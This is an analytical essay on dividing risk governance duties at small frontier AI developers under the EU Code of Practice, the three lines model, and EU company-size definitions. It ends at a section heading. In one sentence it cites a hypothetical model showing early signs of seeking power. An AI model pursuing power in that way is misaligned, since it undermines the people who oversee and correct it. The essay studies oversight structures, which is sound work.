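# Separating risk ownership, oversight and assurance at small frontier AI developers

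## The four duties and why they are kept apart

Risk governance is how a company decides who manages the harm its work could cause, who oversees those people, and who tells the board whether any of it is working. In large companies, several departments share these jobs. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the largest scale or highest capability of the time, may have only fifty or two hundred employees. Can a company that small assign different people to run the risky work, monitor it, check the controls and supervise the whole, or will the same few people do all four, most of them while also trying to release the next model?

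The EU AI Act places extra obligations on companies that provide models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. These companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code, which was published on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Only its Safety and Security chapter, "the Code" for short, deals with systemic risk, and xAI has signed only that chapter.

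### What each duty involves

The division of labour is in Measure 8.1. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), that measure has signatories define four responsibilities across all levels of the company:

- Oversight: supervising the company's processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk.
- Ownership: managing the risks themselves, including those processes, and managing the response to serious incidents.
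- Support and monitoring: helping with the assessment and mitigation work while also checking on it.
- Assurance: giving the board, or another suitable independent body, a judgement on whether the processes are adequate. The judgement comes from inside the company and, as appropriate, from outside it.

"Board" here means what the Code calls the management body. The glossary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* gives that body two functions. The executive function sets strategy and runs the company day to day, and the supervisory function oversees the executives. Depending on national law, different people within one management body or distinct parts of it may perform the two functions.

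A hypothetical release decision shows how the jobs differ. A lab has finished training a model, and tests suggest that it can carry out steps of a cyberattack that the previous model could not. The Head of Research owns this risk. She has the tests run, chooses the safeguards, proposes a release date, and will manage the response if the model contributes to a serious incident. The Chief Risk Officer, who runs neither research nor product, helped write the test plan. He reviews the results, concludes that the testers gave up too early whenever the model refused, and asks for another round. He can take his case to the chief executive, but he still belongs to the management that wants the release.

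The head of internal audit has no view on the release date. She finds in the test records that staff moved the pass mark after seeing the scores, and tells the board that the testing procedure is unreliable. A committee of the board then has three accounts to consider. Its members ask why the pass mark moved and keep asking until management has an answer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), under Measure 4.2, another part of the Code, the decision to go ahead depends on whether the company deems the systemic risks acceptable. That judgement depends heavily on the quality of the information behind it.

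Measure 8.1 separates the duties a little less clearly than the example does. The owner manages the risk assessment process, but the Code's standard terms also assign "conducting risk assessments" to whoever supports and monitors. Two people could read the measure and each conclude that the assessment was the other's job.

### The three lines model

The Code's scheme closely resembles the three lines model, an older scheme from corporate auditing. The model's origin seems uncertain. Jonas Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, mentions theories of military, sporting and quality-control origins, and places the first explicit reference in 2003. Regulators began to recommend the model after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which failures of risk management had helped cause. By 2015, three quarters of the internal auditors in a worldwide survey who knew the model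 said their organisation followed it.

The standard early version of this separation is *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013), published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). Operational managers are the first line, and they own and manage risks. Risk management and compliance staff are the second, and they help the first line and monitor it. Internal audit is the third line and gives the board, which sits above all three, independent assurance about the other two. Under the paper's guidance, all three lines should exist "in some form" whatever the organisation's size, and a company may combine them only in exceptional situations, mainly in small organisations. It should then tell the board how this affects the controls and consider separating the roles later. The paper also recommends professional internal audit for small entities, because they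 may face conditions as complex as larger ones do, with less formal structure.

The IIA (2020) announced a revision of its three lines of defense model on 20 July 2020. It dropped the word "defense" from the name, reasoning that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about protection. For a small company, the more important change is that the lines are now roles and need not be separate departments. A company may blend or separate first and second line roles, and one person may hold both. The defining characteristic of the third line, however, is its independence from management. Internal auditors protect that independence by making no management decisions and giving no assurance on anything they run or have recently run.

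The four duties match this model closely. Measure 8.1 and the 2013 paper both use the phrase "cascading responsibility structure" for the way senior managers delegate parts of a risk to junior ones.

| Duty in the Code | Role in the three lines model | Holder under the Code's standard terms |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Governing body | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
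| Ownership | First line | Executives who run research or product, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Second line | At least one executive with no responsibility for research or product, such as a Chief Risk Officer |
| Assurance | Third line, plus external assurance providers | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit function and outside assurance as appropriate |

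The Code is stricter than the revised IIA model on risk monitoring but looser on assurance. Under the Code's standard terms, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product, a combination the IIA model allows. For assurance, the Code lists internal providers among the levels of the company that can hold duties, but only "if available", and a board sub-committee can do the job instead. A signatory that follows these terms, "as appropriate" to its risks, can presume that it has met the measure, and smaller firms have a lighter set of terms.

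### Why one person should not do it all

The people who built a model know it best, which is a reason to let them judge it. The IIA's 2013 paper acknowledges that one line of defense might be enough in a perfect world.

One problem is that people go easy on their own work. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, observes that the researchers who develop a model often evaluate it during training and may play down worrying results "consciously or not". Even an honest researcher who has spent a year on a model will think of innocent explanations for an odd result sooner than a stranger would. A second reviewer of almost any rank helps, and some developers already have one. Before a release, a separate team may test the model with prompts its developers have not seen, and METR, an outside research organisation, has evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

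Pay and standing are harder to deal with, because a second reader whose bonus depends on the launch has the same bias as the first. In banking, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the three lines had failed in part because they had blurred into each other, and because front-line staff, who earned their pay by bringing in revenue, outranked risk, compliance and audit staff in practice. The Chartered IIA's *Risk management and internal audit* recounts the finding and adds that the Commission wanted three separate lines, with distinct authority for internal control. Schuett sees a similar pressure in AI. When he wrote, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind included commitments to pause if safeguards fell short of a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people who assess the safeguards have a strong incentive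 to find them good enough. In a start-up whose staff all hold shares, naming one of them risk officer does not remove that incentive.

The remaining difficulty is that people rarely contradict those who can dismiss them. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Executives may likewise tell the board what they think it wants to hear, and non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. Schuett's example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 and reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from it. He cautions that many details were not public, and he does not claim that an auditor would have changed the outcome. A risk officer who answers only to the chief executive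 is in much the same position as the engineer. Besides separating the tasks, a developer therefore needs someone who can report to the board without going through the people the reports are about.

The Code has provisions against the same pressures. Measure 8.3 lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including incentives and "sufficient independence" for staff who assess systemic risk, and no retaliation against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

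### Independence and objectivity

Auditors want separation to provide independence and objectivity, which are easily confused. Independence depends on a person's position, meaning whom they report to, who can remove them, and which records they can open. Objectivity is a state of mind, a readiness to follow the evidence to a conclusion that nobody in the organization wants.

Independence and objectivity can exist without each other. A safety researcher who works for the Head of Research may be entirely objective, but she is not independent, and her report reaches the board only if her boss passes it on. An outside consultant may have no ties to the company and still share its enthusiasm too fully to ask awkward questions. Of the two, a company can design only for independence. The IIA's revised model bases independence on accountability to the board, unrestricted access to people and data,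 and freedom from interference in planning and carrying out audits. In practice, the board hires and fires the chief audit executive and can meet that person without management present. The Code's glossary similarly defines an "independent external" party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and whose conclusions the company does not control. A regulator can check nearly all of this from contracts and an organisation chart, but nobody can check objectivity that way, which is probably why rules rely so heavily on reporting lines.

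A good position in the organization does not guarantee that internal audit will stay independent. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence it, and Schuett describes staying independent as a continuing struggle for every internal audit function.

The distinction matters for a small lab because it may well have objective people but no independent posts for them. The IIA holds that second line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. So if a fifty-person company has a conscientious safety lead but no auditor or outside reviewer, its board learns about risk only from management.

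### Schuett's proposal for AI companies

The debate about AI companies in particular starts with Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. In 2022 he found no concrete proposal for how these companies might adopt the three lines, so he wrote one. It covers big technology companies such as Google and Microsoft, and what he called medium-sized research labs, such as DeepMind and OpenAI.

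In Schuett's version, responsibility for risk at a lab starts with the senior researchers who lead individual projects and rises through any managers to an executive in charge of research or product. He prefers a single executive because sharing the job dilutes responsibility. The second line consists of a risk management team and the lawyers. He noted that labs usually had no dedicated risk team, so they would have to set one up or give the work to people in other teams. A small lab would naturally turn to its safety or policy staff, but Schuett was wary of that because such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

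Schuett's most important point for small developers is that medium-sized research labs "usually do not have an internal audit team" and would have to create one or give at least one person the job. Big technology companies mostly had auditors already, but these paid little attention to the risks AI poses to society. He suggested that an independent ethics board might take on some third-line work, typically alongside internal audit.

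He found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better, but the most relevant study he cites surveyed only 37 chief audit executives, at multinational companies in Germany that are very different from an AI lab. It found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones, which does not show that risk actually fell. The scandals and crises that the model failed to prevent are weak evidence against it, since poor implementation could also explain them. Critics add that second line staff often lack the expertise to challenge the first line and see only what it chooses to show them, and that when several people share responsibility, none of them may take it. The case for separation rests mostly on the reasoning about human behaviour set out above, which I find persuasive,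 though it is not empirical evidence that separation reduces risk.

Schuett's later paper argues specifically for the third line, internal audit. As far as public information showed at the time, frontier developers had no internal audit function, chief risk officer or board risk committee. He argues that internal auditors could identify evaluation methods that do not work, give the board a second source of information and receive reports from whistleblowers. The chief risk officer reports the size of the risk to the board, and the chief audit executive advises the board on how reliable that report is.

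Schuett also described the drawbacks of internal audit. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, and he thought an internal auditor would plausibly have found flaws in the risk assessment and delayed the release by further weeks or months. Few candidates know both auditing and AI, so a lab would have to train one kind of specialist in the other's field. This is a heavier burden on a company where a single hire is a noticeable share of the payroll than on one with thousands of staff.

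Schuett pointed out that the AI Act has no rules on internal audit, but that the code of practice then being drafted might include some. When the Code was published in 2025, assurance was one of its four duties.

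## Which frontier developers count as small

The Code has lighter terms for smaller signatories, so someone has to decide which signatories are small. The usual measures of size, such as headcount, sales and physical assets, agree for most businesses but can conflict at an AI lab. For example, a company of fifty people may have raised three billion dollars and have no sales.

The EU decides whether a company is small by its headcount, annual turnover (sales) and balance sheet total (everything the company owns, including cash). It separately uses training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, to decide whether to presume that the company's model carries systemic risk. Some US state laws use revenue. Headcount matters most in determining whether a company can fill four separate roles, though money determines how much help a short-staffed company can buy.

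### Fewer than 250 people, and one of two money tests

The EU's standard definition of a small company is more than twenty years old. Under the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003), a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) employs fewer than 250 people and has a turnover of no more than €50 million "and/or" a balance sheet total of no more than €43 million. The headcount limit is compulsory. Of the two financial limits, a company has to meet only one:

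SME = staff under 250 AND (turnover up to €50m OR balance sheet up to €43m)

Safe Superintelligence shows why the "or" between the turnover and balance sheet limits matters. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded the company in 2024, said in a November 2025 interview that it had raised $3 billion. Its headcount is unconfirmed but usually put at about fifty, and four times that number would still be under the limit. It has no product and presumably almost no sales. Even if it had spent half its money, the rest would be roughly thirty times the balance sheet limit, but turnover near zero satisfies the financial test by itself.

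The European Commission allowed this on purpose in 2003, though with other companies in mind. It explained in the recitals that turnover alone would be a poor guide because trade and distribution firms naturally have higher sales than manufacturers. It therefore added a balance sheet limit and let a company exceed one of the two. A wholesaler with high sales and thin margins can stay an SME, and so can an AI lab with enormous assets and no revenue.

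Neither financial test measures spending, which is the clearest sign of a frontier developer's size. If a lab rents its chips from a cloud provider, larger training runs use up more of its cash and shrink its balance sheet, so it could spend a billion euros in a year and look smaller at the end.

Headcount is measured in annual work units, so someone who works half the year counts as half a unit. Employees, owner-managers, working partners and people whom national law treats as employees all count, but apprentices do not. People who label data or test models for an outside supplier would normally count towards the supplier's headcount. A lab could therefore have fewer than 250 staff by this measure and still depend on many more people.

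### Which small mid-cap figures apply

In May 2025, the European Commission defined a new class above the SME, the small mid-cap enterprise (SMC), in its *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025). An SMC is a company that is not an SME, employs fewer than 750 people, and has a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, a ceiling that a Council of the EU paper also gives. These limits are three times those for SMEs and, as with SMEs, a company needs to meet only one of the two financial limits. So a lab with 600 employees, €100 million in sales and €4 billion in the bank is an SMC.

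The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), published two months later, provides in Recital (h) for simplified compliance by SMEs and SMCs "as proportionate", but gives no figures. The AI Act itself defined neither class until the summer of 2026, when the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added both definitions. It refers to the 2003 Recommendation for SMEs and the May 2025 Recommendation for SMCs. The limits under the AI Act are therefore 750 staff and €150 million or €129 million.

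A separate package, Omnibus IV, contains higher figures that are easy to mistake for a replacement. Council and Parliament negotiators reached a provisional deal on it in June 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms* reported that the deal would let an SMC have up to 999 employees and either €200 million in turnover or €172 million on its balance sheet. Three of the Parliament's committees had asked for these figures, according to the European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies*. The full Parliament adopted the SMC regulation in November 2026 by 572 votes to 44, with 42 abstentions, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Imprese* reported. The European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026), last updated on 27 November, noted that the package would come into force only after the Council formally adopted it.

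Even then it should not change the AI Act's limits. The agreed text, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), sets the higher figures "for the purpose of the Omnibus IV package". The package amends laws on data protection, trade defence, share prospectuses, batteries, fluorinated gases, financial markets and critical infrastructure, but not the AI Act. In late July, weeks after the provisional deal, ACT (2026), a trade association for smaller technology companies, was still telling its members to check themselves against 750 employees and €150 million.

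Once the Council adopts the package, a lab with 800 staff and €180 million in sales could count as a small mid-cap when it issues a share prospectus but as a large company when it releases a model. Lawmakers seem to have noticed the general problem, since the agreed text requires the Commission to review the definition within five years, with the aim of further harmonisation. It is unclear whether the AI Act's cross-reference would include any higher limits that the Commission set in its Recommendation before then. The Omnibus IV text refers to the original version of the Recommendation, but the AI Act's definition has no such wording.

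Frontier developers also gain little from the new definitions. The Omnibus extended several reliefs to SMCs, such as simplified technical documentation, but these mostly apply to providers of high-risk AI systems rather than of general-purpose models. ACT complained that the general-purpose rules "weren't touched". For a company that trains general-purpose models, size matters mainly under the Code.

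### Who owns the company, and since when

The European Commission's 2003 rules sort companies by ownership so that a thirty-person subsidiary of a very large company does not qualify as a small business. An autonomous company counts only its own staff and finances. If another enterprise holds 25% or more of its capital or voting rights, the two are partners, and the company adds a share of the partner's figures equal to the stake. If another enterprise controls it, the two are linked, and the company adds all of the other's figures. Control can mean a majority of the votes, the right to appoint or remove most of the board, or a dominant influence through a contract or the articles of association.

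Suppose a lab has 100 employees and a chip company with 10,000 employees buys 30% of it. The lab's headcount for the test becomes 100 + 0.30 × 10,000 = 3,100, so it is neither an SME nor an SMC. If the chip company bought 24% instead, the lab's headcount would stay at 100.

The type of investor matters as much as the size of the stake. A company still counts as autonomous if venture capital companies, institutional investors, universities or non-profit research centres hold 25% or more of it, provided that they do not control it. The Commission wanted to encourage equity financing, and it presumed that such investors have no dominant influence as long as they stay out of management. The exemption covers business angels, wealthy individuals who regularly invest in young companies, only while their combined investment is below €1.25 million. Safe Superintelligence raised more than two thousand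 times that limit, which suggests that the drafters expected much smaller sums. Any part of the money that came from venture funds does not count against the company's SME status.

*Making the EU SME definition fit for SMEs*, a paper on growth finance by the business lobby BusinessEurope, argues that technical provisions in the definition "artificially deprive" some companies of SME status. That may be a fair complaint for an ordinary start-up, but a frontier lab financed by venture funds is unlikely to lose SME status because of them.

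The AI Act's definition of an SME cites only Article 2 of the 2003 Annex, which contains the ceilings. The provisions on partner and linked companies are in Articles 3 to 6, so a lawyer for a lab with a large parent might argue that the ownership rules do not apply. That argument looks weak, because under Recital 6 of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's regulation the definition corresponds to the one in the Annex as a whole, and ceilings mean little without rules for what to count. It would still be better to settle the point before a parent company depends on it.

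The timing of the size test favours fast-growing companies. The test uses the latest approved annual accounts, and a company that crosses a limit loses its status only if it stays over for two consecutive accounting periods. A new company with no approved accounts uses an estimate made in good faith. For example, a lab with 200 employees in 2025, 600 in 2026 and 1,200 in 2027 remains an SME until it closes its 2027 accounts. The rule presumably keeps a company with one unusually good year from changing regimes twice, but a frontier developer can outgrow both smaller classes before the first change takes effect.

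### The 10^25 line

Whether the Code's Safety and Security chapter matters to a company depends on its models, not its size. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A company can rebut this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if it is as capable as those above it.

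For a large language model there is a rough way to estimate the figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model reads. The factor of six comes from two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to calculate how the parameter should change. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count.

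DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that its V3 model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Moonshot AI, also Chinese, reported in July 2025 that its Kimi K2 model had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3 × 10^24. Both estimates leave out later stages of training, such as practice on problems with checkable answers, so the true totals are higher. Newer models from both companies probably used more. A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold, at 1.2 × 10^25.

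Small companies have already reached this scale of training compute. Inflection AI had about seventy employees when it announced Inflection-2 in November 2023, and it reported using about 10^25 FLOP to train the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, has estimated about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large 2, which the French company Mistral AI released in July 2024, when it had well under 250 staff. That estimate is uncertain because Mistral did not publish the inputs needed to calculate it. Training compute depends far more on how many chips a developer can pay for than on how many people it employs.

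The chairs and vice-chairs who led work on the Code's safety chapter had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic risk obligations, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that the compute threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, with estimates of hundreds of models above it within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, give companies a quick way to contest the presumption, or consider measures other than compute.

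If the chairs are right and the threshold does not change, many of the newcomers will probably be small. Training with a fixed amount of compute gets cheaper as chips improve, so a company that could not afford 10^25 FLOP in 2023 may be able to a few years later. Small signatories with models some way behind the frontier would then be common. A company like Safe Superintelligence, if it releases anything, is more likely to be both small and at the frontier, which is a harder case for any rule that eases requirements based on company size.

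### Six developers

The table applies the AI Act's limits to six companies that people often describe as small. Most of the headcounts are press estimates, and companies in this field grow quickly, so the results may be inaccurate or out of date.

| Developer | Staff | Money | Probable class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (US) | About 50, unconfirmed | $3bn raised by November 2025, no product | SME |
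| Thinking Machines Lab (US) | Under 250 in 2025, unconfirmed | $2bn raised in July 2025, sales unpublished | SME |
| DeepSeek (China) | About 200, unconfirmed | Financed by its founder's hedge fund | SME alone, perhaps larger with the fund |
| Moonshot AI (China) | About 300, unconfirmed | Alibaba held about 36% in March 2024 | Large while a stake of that size lasts, otherwise SMC |
| MiniMax (China) | 385 in September 2025, from its prospectus | About $53m in sales in nine months of 2025 | SMC |
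| Mistral AI (France) | About 350 in 2025, unconfirmed | €1.7bn raised in September 2025 | SMC, or large once its sales show in the accounts |

The AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including providers in third countries, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Safe Superintelligence has put no model on the market, so its SME status is hypothetical for now. Thinking Machines Lab, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded in 2025, started by selling a service for adapting other developers' open models. It will stay an SME as long as it has fewer than 250 people and its sales do not pass €50 million, however much more venture capital it raises.

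DeepSeek is the hardest to classify. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls High-Flyer, the hedge fund that paid for the lab. When one person controls two companies, the 2003 rules link them only if they do business in the same market or in adjacent ones, meaning markets directly upstream or downstream. Trading securities and training language models do not look adjacent, but High-Flyer bought many of the chips that DeepSeek used, and a supplier of computing power is upstream of an AI lab. If the fund itself held a majority of DeepSeek's votes, the two would be linked whatever their markets. Press accounts differ on whether the fund or Liang owns the lab.

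A linked fund could be enough by itself to stop DeepSeek from counting as an SME. An SME must have fewer than 250 staff, so if DeepSeek has 200, a linked fund with only 50 of its own would bring the total to the limit. The fund's fee income would also count towards turnover.

Whether Moonshot AI counts as small depends on how much of it is owned by Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Alibaba disclosed a stake of about 36% in its accounts to March 2024. As an operating business, Alibaba would struggle to qualify as a venture capital company or an institutional investor, so Moonshot would have to add 36% of Alibaba's workforce to its own. Alibaba has well over 100,000 employees, so this would add at least 36,000 to Moonshot's few hundred. Moonshot has since raised more money, which may have diluted Alibaba's stake. If the stake has fallen below 25%, none of Alibaba's employees count and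 Moonshot becomes a small mid-cap. In either case, Moonshot would have the same staff to fill four separate roles.

The figures for MiniMax are the most reliable because it had to publish them when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. With 385 people, it was too big to be an SME. Its 2025 sales, projected from the first nine months, would be about $71 million, well under the SMC limit. As a public company, it also has audited accounts and disclosure duties that the other five may lack.

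Mistral is outgrowing the smaller size classes. ASML led its 2025 funding round and ended up with about 11% of the company, too little to count as a partner. But that round alone took Mistral's assets far over €129 million, so its SMC status depends on keeping turnover under €150 million. Press reports in early 2026 put its annualised revenue at more than $400 million. That figure is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, not a full year's sales, but if the pace held, Mistral would exceed both financial limits in its 2026 accounts. If 2025 was its first year with 250 or more staff, the two-year rule would keep it an SME until the 2026 accounts close.

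## What the EU Code of Practice asks of smaller developers

Measure 8.1 eases three of its four duties for smaller companies (SMEs and SMCs) that sign the Code. Read literally, the easier terms would let two people divide all four duties between them. It is less clear whether the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, would accept that reading. Other parts of the Code weigh against it, at least for a company whose model is at the frontier.

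### The two sets of terms

The table compares the two versions in the final text from the European Commission.

| Duty | Standard terms | Terms for SMEs and SMCs |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board in its supervisory function, or one or more suitable independent bodies | One supervisory member may hold the main responsibility |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or product, with managers under them responsible for parts of the work | The same |
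| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, who must not also run research, product or other work that may produce systemic risk | At least one executive, with no express bar on running research or product |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit, a sub-committee or similar, with an audit function or equivalent and outside assurance as appropriate | The board in its supervisory function periodically assesses the company's processes, for example by approving the Framework assessment |

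A small company may assign oversight "primarily" to one supervisory member, which suggests that the others keep some responsibility, though the Code does not specify how much. The risk ownership requirement did not need to be relaxed for small companies, because a lab of any size has someone in charge of research.

The two versions differ most on monitoring. Under the sentence for smaller companies, they need only "at least one individual" on the executive side with the task of monitoring, and the sentence does not repeat the ban on running research or product development. The more natural reading is that this lifts the ban. The standard terms already require at least one monitoring executive, so if the ban stayed in force, the extra sentence would give small companies almost nothing they didn't already have. A cautious lawyer might still argue that the ban applies, since the sentence does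 not expressly replace it.

For assurance, the supervisory members of a small company's board judge for themselves whether its risk processes are adequate. The drafters suggest that they can do so by approving the assessment of the Framework, the document in which a signatory sets out how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk. Once it has a model on the market, the signatory must review the Framework at least every twelve months. The review covers whether the Framework still suits the risks and whether staff have followed it, including any breaches and the reasons for them.

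Measure 8.1 defines assurance as something a company provides to its supervisory board members. Under the easier terms, those members both make and receive the judgement, so assurance becomes another form of oversight. They may be independent of management but have no separate source of evidence. The Code does not specify who writes the Framework assessment. In a lab without auditors, the obvious author is a safety researcher who works for the Head of Research, so the board would be approving an assessment written by the people being assessed.

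The twelve months start when the company releases the model, so the board could also approve its first assessment as late as a year after release, unless an incident or a major change triggers an earlier review.

### Counting the people

Under the standard terms, a company needs about five people:

committee (2) + owner (1) + monitoring executive (1) + head of internal audit (1) = 5

A committee needs at least two members, since the drafters treat a single member as the easier alternative. The ban means that the owner and the monitoring executive must be different people. The head of internal audit judges management's work for the board, so should be neither an executive nor one of the directors who receive the report. The total could fall from five people to four if a sub-committee of the same directors provided the assurance, which the terms seem to allow. These totals exclude audit staff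 and outside firms.

Under the easier terms, the minimum is two:

supervisory member (1) + executive (1) = 2

The supervisory member oversees the risk processes and, if nobody else sits on the supervisory side of the board, also carries out the periodic assessment. The executive runs research, owns the risk and monitors it. Both versions also expect managers below the owner to do some of the work, but a lab would have these managers anyway. The ownership terms refer to executives in the plural, though the examples are a Head of Research "or" a Head of Product, so one executive who runs both is probably enough.

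This minimum is the same for a company with 30 employees and for one with 700, as long as both meet the financial tests.

In the earlier example of a model with new cyberattack skills, the Chief Risk Officer noticed that the testers had given up too early whenever the model refused, and the head of internal audit found that staff had moved the pass mark. A two-person arrangement would have neither of these checks, so the Head of Research would be responsible for noticing both problems in her own team's tests. The supervisory member would learn of them only if the Head of Research reported them or the next Framework assessment mentioned them.

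### Testing the two-person reading

Two people is a more defensible minimum for the four duties than a single founder, although national company law might permit one person to hold them all. Delaware, where many American start-ups are incorporated, allows a board with one director, and a French *société par actions simplifiée*, a common form for start-ups, needs only a president. But under the Code's glossary, the supervisory function consists of "overseeing and monitoring executive decision-making", and different people or distinct parts of the management body perform the two functions. A founder who reviews his own decisions fits neither description. The glossary says that the functions "may" be organised in these ways, which leaves a little room for argument.

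The glossary gives much less guidance on who the second person should be. Its strict definition of "independent external" covers outside evaluators and reviewers, but it has no equivalent test for a supervisory board member. Measure 8.1 refers to the supervisory side of the board "or another suitable independent body", and the word "another" implies that the drafters expected the supervisory side to be independent too. A venture investor with a large stake could probably take the role. A co-founder with a board seat and no executive job might also qualify, although she may have as much to gain from a release as the Head of Research.

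A company with no supervisory board can set up a separate council or board for the purpose. This may suit some start-ups better than changing their articles of association, because the members need not be directors.

Measure 8.3, which has no exception for small companies, commits signatories to making sure that everyone with responsibility for systemic risk takes "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include freedom to challenge decisions about systemic risk, and independence and the right incentives for staff who assess it. A Head of Research who monitors her own work is not independent and usually lacks those incentives. However, the signs are examples and not a checklist, so a small company could point to others, such as well-used internal reporting channels. Anonymous surveys are another example, but the answers would be hard to keep anonymous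 in a safety team of three.

The broadest objection rests on recital (i), in which signatories accept that all the Code's measures "shall be interpreted in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks". It would be hard to argue that an arrangement in which nobody checks the owner's work serves that objective. But the drafters banned combining the two jobs at larger companies and left the ban out for smaller ones. Reading the ban back in would contradict that deliberate choice and leave the easier terms with little effect.

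The two arguments can be reconciled. A small company may give both jobs to one executive, but she has to do the monitoring as well as hold the title. If she cannot show when she reviewed a test, what she found or what changed as a result, the AI Office would have good grounds to conclude that the company had not meaningfully assigned the monitoring duty.

### What the presumption is worth

A signatory that does not follow the terms in the table loses the presumption of compliance, but it can still argue that it has met Measure 8.1's general requirement to define responsibilities clearly and allocate them to suit its governance structure and complexity. That requirement lists assurance providers only "if available", so a fifty-person lab does not break the Code just because it has no auditor.

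The presumption is also conditional on signatories adhering to the terms "as appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, without reference to company size. The condition probably makes little difference for a small company whose model is some way behind the frontier. For a company of sixty people with one of the most capable models in the world, it gives the AI Office a direct reason to say that two people are too few. A company with a less risky model might read the same phrase as permission to do less, and the wording supports that too.

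According to its stated objectives, the Code serves as a guide for demonstrating compliance with the AI Act, but adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The easier terms for smaller companies have a weaker legal basis than they appear to. Recital (h), which allows these companies simplified compliance, gives exemption from some reporting commitments as its only example and cites Article 56(5) of the AI Act. Under that article, reporting commitments and performance indicators should reflect differences in size and capacity between participants. The article covers what companies report to the AI Office and does not mention who inside a company should check whom, so the easier governance terms depend on the more general idea of proportionality.

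The Code's reporting relief is also modest. In the Model Report, a developer explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. Smaller signatories must still submit this report but may include less detail, though only "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". They may also ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluation and with monitoring after release, which the Office "may" provide. Apart from these provisions and Measure 8.1, the chapter treats signatories of every size alike.

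### Duties that do not shrink

Measure 8.2 is probably the most demanding of the requirements that the Code does not relax for smaller developers. It requires a signatory's management bodies to oversee whether people with risk responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. How much is enough depends on the risks of the company's models, not on the company's size. Computing power is often the hardest resource for a small lab to spare, because a chip running a safety test can't be used for training. If the executive who wants to finish training also decides how much computing power the testers get, the board has to notice when they get too little.

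Developers of every size must meet the same test for releasing a model, which is that its systemic risks are acceptable. The evidence has to come from qualified evaluation teams, whose members might have a relevant PhD or three years' experience in the field. The Code suggests allowing at least twenty business days for most evaluations. A fifty-person lab may have very few people with those qualifications, and they are likely to be the people who trained the model.

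After a serious incident, the deadlines for the first report to the AI Office depend on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

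The deadlines run from when the company learns, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that its model was involved. The company then reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It has to keep the records for at least five years. The level of detail depends on the severity of the incident. In a two-person arrangement, the Head of Research would manage the response, have her own team analyse the cause, and then monitor the quality of that analysis, all under these deadlines.

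A small signatory must also describe in its Framework how it allocates responsibility for systemic risk, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the Framework. If a lab relies on two people, the AI Office will be able to see this, and see which executive holds two jobs.

### How the wording changed between drafts

The Code's drafters published several versions for comment. The changes between versions show which parts of the terms for small companies the drafters chose and which were left over from the structure of earlier drafts.

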